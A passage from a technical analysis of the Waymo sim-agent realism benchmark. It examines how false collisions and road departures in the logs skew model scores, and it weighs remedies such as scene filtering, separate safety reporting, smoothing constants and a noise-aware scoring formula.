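| Imitation model | 0.7818 | 0.805 | 0.795 |
| Self-play model | 0.6750 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| Random motion | 0.4459 | 0.485 | 0.497 |

The correction lowered the self-play score by 0.062 and the imitation score by 0.023, so the old code made the gap between them look much smaller. Cornelisse reports that the imitation model's corrected score almost equals its score on Waymo's leaderboard. The corrected scores may still be slightly too high, because Emerge Lab's version leaves out traffic lights and height.

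On the clean scenes, the self-play model scores 0.107 lower than the imitation model. False collisions and road departures cannot explain this gap, because the log has none in these scenes. The motion score is 0.520 for the imitation model and 0.280 for the self-play model, which at a weight of 0.20 would account for 0.048 of the gap. This estimate is rough because the published group scores do not add up exactly to the totals.

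The self-play model's rollouts also vary little. Its average rollout is 11.4 metres from the log and its closest is 10.8 metres away, even though each agent receives its logged endpoint as a goal. The corresponding averages for the imitation model, which doesn't receive the endpoints, are 3.1 and 1.1 metres. The self-play reward doesn't encourage agents to arrive when a person would.

To measure the effect of logged errors, we need to compare each model's score on clean and unfiltered scenes. Only the old code allows this, since the current documentation has no table for unfiltered scenes. The imitation model scored 0.010 higher on the clean scenes, while the self-play model's score stayed the same. Removing false events should have raised the self-play model's score if they were the main reason it was low.

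This is weak evidence, though. The clean scenes may differ from the others in many ways, such as having fewer parked cars. A self-play agent whose logged endpoint lies in an unmapped car park will also try to drive there, so it may reproduce some logged departures. And if the old code exponentiated before averaging over road users, as the automated summary of the correction indicates, it would have penalised each mismatch much less than Waymo does. Rerunning the 10,000 scenes with the corrected code would be more informative, especially if Emerge Lab also published collision and off-road rates.

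### Dropping suspect road users or scenes

A benchmark could exclude every scene in which the log shows a collision or road departure. This would remove nearly all the false collisions and departures, but also many good scenes. About a fifth of the trajectories that Cornelisse examined contained one of these events. The filter would drop about 20% of scenes if the events were all concentrated in the same scenes, and 74% if they were independent and each scene had six scored road users. Yet Wang and colleagues found false events in only about 6% of scenes.

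The filter would drop many scenes with tight gaps, so the remaining scenes would be easier than ordinary traffic. The filtered benchmark would therefore penalise a simulator less for driving badly in narrow streets.

The filter also biases the benchmark because it selects scenes by what happened in them. Suppose 20% of drivers on a road turn into a car park that the map omits. The filter removes those drivers and keeps the 80% who continue along the road. A realistic model turns in 20% of its rollouts, so it gives the logged outcome a probability of 0.8 in every remaining scene, while a model that never turns gives it a probability of 1. The cleaned benchmark would reward models for being more cautious than people, even though the log no longer contains any errors.

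Excluding only the mislabelled road user loses less data. In the kerb scene, the reconstructed off-road likelihoods for the other five road users would be 0.994 for the safer model and 0.967 for the imitation model, so the safer model would score higher. Waymo could keep even more data by ignoring only the faulty feature and still scoring the mislabelled car's speed and its distance from other cars.

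The remaining difficulty is deciding which events are false. Some checks use only the model's initial input, such as whether two boxes already overlap. Leaving out the collision feature for road users flagged this way would not favour any later behaviour. For events that begin during the simulation, a person has to review the scene. At one minute per scene, reviewing the 9,000 to 33,000 test scenes that the strict filter would drop would take 150 to 550 hours. That is a lot of work for a university group but manageable for a company that runs a public benchmark, such as Waymo, which also has the original sensor recordings.

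Repairing a scene is better than dropping it when the correct position is clear. Emerge Lab offers a browser-based editor in which researchers can open a Waymo scene, move a car's path or a road edge, and export the result. But two researchers might repair the same scene differently, so their scores would be comparable only if they used the same edited files.

### Grading safety separately

Cornelisse's main proposal is to take collisions and road departures out of the realism score and report them separately. The kerb scene shows the effect. If we remove the off-road likelihood from Wang and colleagues' scores and rescale the remaining weights to add up to one, the imitation model scores 0.676 and the safer model 0.675. Their off-road rates are 6.7% and 0.5% respectively. Reporting the two measures separately shows that the models drive about equally realistically, but that the imitation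 model leaves the road much more often.

Reporting realism and safety scores separately solves most of the problem with almost no extra work, because researchers already calculate both. But a leaderboard has to rank models in a single order, so if one model is slightly more realistic and another slightly safer, somebody has to decide how much each difference matters. Waymo makes that decision for everyone by using fixed weights, even for developers whose tests need different kinds of traffic.

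Separate rates would still depend on the quality of the boxes and the map. Cornelisse and colleagues expect self-play to produce reliable agents if researchers can define precisely what an agent should do, such as stay on the road. That rule is imprecise when the map leaves out places where people are allowed to drive.

The strictest version of the hard constraints that Cornelisse proposes would disqualify any rollout with a collision or road departure. A model would then never gain by reproducing a false collision or departure from the log. But a copy of the log would also be disqualified wherever the log shows such an event, and every model would be disqualified in scenes where bounding boxes overlap at the start.

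A limit on the overall rate would be more practical. For example, a benchmark could require that a model's simulated cars cause new collisions in fewer than 1% of cases, then rank the models that qualify by realism. Agents that stand still might meet this limit, but they would rank low. The number would be arbitrary, and a developer who wants to simulate distracted drivers would need a different one. The limit should also apply only to collisions that the sim agents cause. Otherwise, as Montali and colleagues warn, a simulator could pass by removing the crashes that a bad planner should have.

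### Dividing by the copied log's score

The highest possible realism score depends on how varied the recorded driving is, so 0.78 can be excellent on one set of scenes and mediocre on another. Cornelisse suggests dividing each score by the copied log's score. On Emerge Lab's clean scenes, the imitation model reaches 96% of the copied log's score, the self-play model 83% and random motion 55%.

Expressing results as a percentage of the limit also makes different versions of the score easier to compare. The 2023 winner scored 0.645, or 89% of the limit set by the copied log's 0.722. SMART-R1 scored 0.7858 under the 2025 scoring, or 95% of the 0.829 limit. The weights changed between the two versions, so the percentages still don't measure exactly the same thing.

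Dividing the scores does not correct for logged errors, because every model's score on a single set of scenes is divided by the same number and the ranking stays the same. Cornelisse's edited copies, which never collide or leave the road, would get about 87% on this scale, while the copies that repeat the errors would get 100%. Dividing each feature's score separately would not help, because the copied log already scores 1.000 on collisions and road departures.

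Cornelisse's suggestion to smooth the histograms has a similar limitation. Smoothing would remove sudden jumps in the likelihood of a distance or speed, but a yes/no feature has no intermediate values to smooth across.

### Raising the smoothing constant

A larger smoothing constant does reduce the penalty for disagreeing with the log. In the reconstructed kerb scene, where the log wrongly shows one of six scored road users leaving the road, different constants give these off-road likelihoods:

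| Smoothing constant | Safer model | Imitation model | Imitation model's lead in the realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.149 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.055 |

The imitation model's likelihood barely changes because it reproduced the logged event in 8 rollouts.

But a larger constant also raises the scores of unsafe models. If the log correctly shows a car staying on the road and a model drives it onto the pavement in all 32 rollouts, using a constant of 0.1 instead of 0.001 raises the off-road likelihood from 0.18 to 0.38. A safe model gets the same increase when the log is wrong.

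The smoothing constant has a useful interpretation. If an event occurs in $c$ of 32 rollouts, the smoothed probability can be written as

$$\frac{c+a}{32+2a} = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\frac{c}{32}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{a}{32+2a}.$$

This is the probability of seeing the event in the log if the model's rate is right but the log records the wrong outcome with probability $\varepsilon$. The assumed error rate is one in 32,000 with $a=0.001$, one in 322 with $a=0.1$, and one in 34 with $a=1$. Using the smallest value therefore amounts to assuming that the log is almost never wrong, although nobody chose it for that reason.

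### Scoring with a known error rate

The formula also suggests that a better remedy is to use a realistic error rate and treat false and missed events separately. None of the studies of the Waymo score has tested the derivation below.

Let $p$ be the share of rollouts in which a model makes a car leave the road. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the log shows a departure when there was none, and $\beta$ the probability that it misses a real one. If the model is right about how often the car leaves the road, the log will show a departure with probability

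$$P(\text{logged departure}) = (1-\beta)\,p + \alpha\,(1-p).$$

The first term covers real departures that the log records, and the second covers false ones. A noise-aware score would use this probability in place of $p$. The model would then only have to predict what the car does, because the formula accounts for the recording errors.

Suppose the real driver never leaves the road, and the log shows a false departure 4% of the time but never misses a real one. With $\alpha=0.04$, a model that always stays on the road gives a logged departure a probability of 4%, which matches the rate in the log. Under the present score, the model would have to drive off the road in some rollouts to give it the same probability.

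The table gives the expected off-road likelihood in this case for a scene with six scored road users, including the uncertain car. The model matches the log perfectly for the other five, and the noise-aware row applies the 4% only to the uncertain car.

| Scoring rule | Never leaves the road | Leaves it in 1 of 32 rollouts | Leaves it in 8 of 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing constant 0.001 | 0.967 | 0.977 | 0.947 |
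| Smoothing constant 0.1 | 0.972 | 0.975 | 0.944 |
| Smoothing constant 1 | 0.953 | 0.951 | 0.921 |
| Noise-aware, $\alpha=0.04$ | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.941 |

A constant of 0.1 reduces the gain from one bad rollout from 0.010 to about 0.002. The last two rules remove the gain, so the safest model scores best under them. A constant of 1 does this more crudely, because it implies that the log misses real departures as often as it records false ones, and it lowers the score for all six road users.

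The noise-aware score would still rank the safer model lower in some scenes. In the kerb scene, with $\alpha=0.04$ for the mislabelled car, the imitation model's lead in the realism score would shrink from 0.149 to 0.051. The safer model would make up the difference over many similar scenes, most of which have correct logs.

The main difficulty is estimating the error rate $\alpha$. If the true rate is 4% but the benchmark assumes 1%, the best-scoring model in the six-user example still leaves the road in about 1.2% of rollouts, compared with 2.2% when the benchmark assumes no errors. If the assumed rate is too high, the score treats real turns into car parks as recording errors and penalises a model too little for never making those turns.

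A single rate for the whole dataset would also be wrong for most cars, because the risk of a false departure depends on how close a car is to the kerb. Waymo could estimate separate rates by having people check a random sample of logged events against the sensor recordings and grouping the results by the car's distance from the kerb and from other cars at the start of the simulation. The 6% from Wang and colleagues' manual review is a starting point, but it is a rate per scene, and the formula uses a rate per road user.
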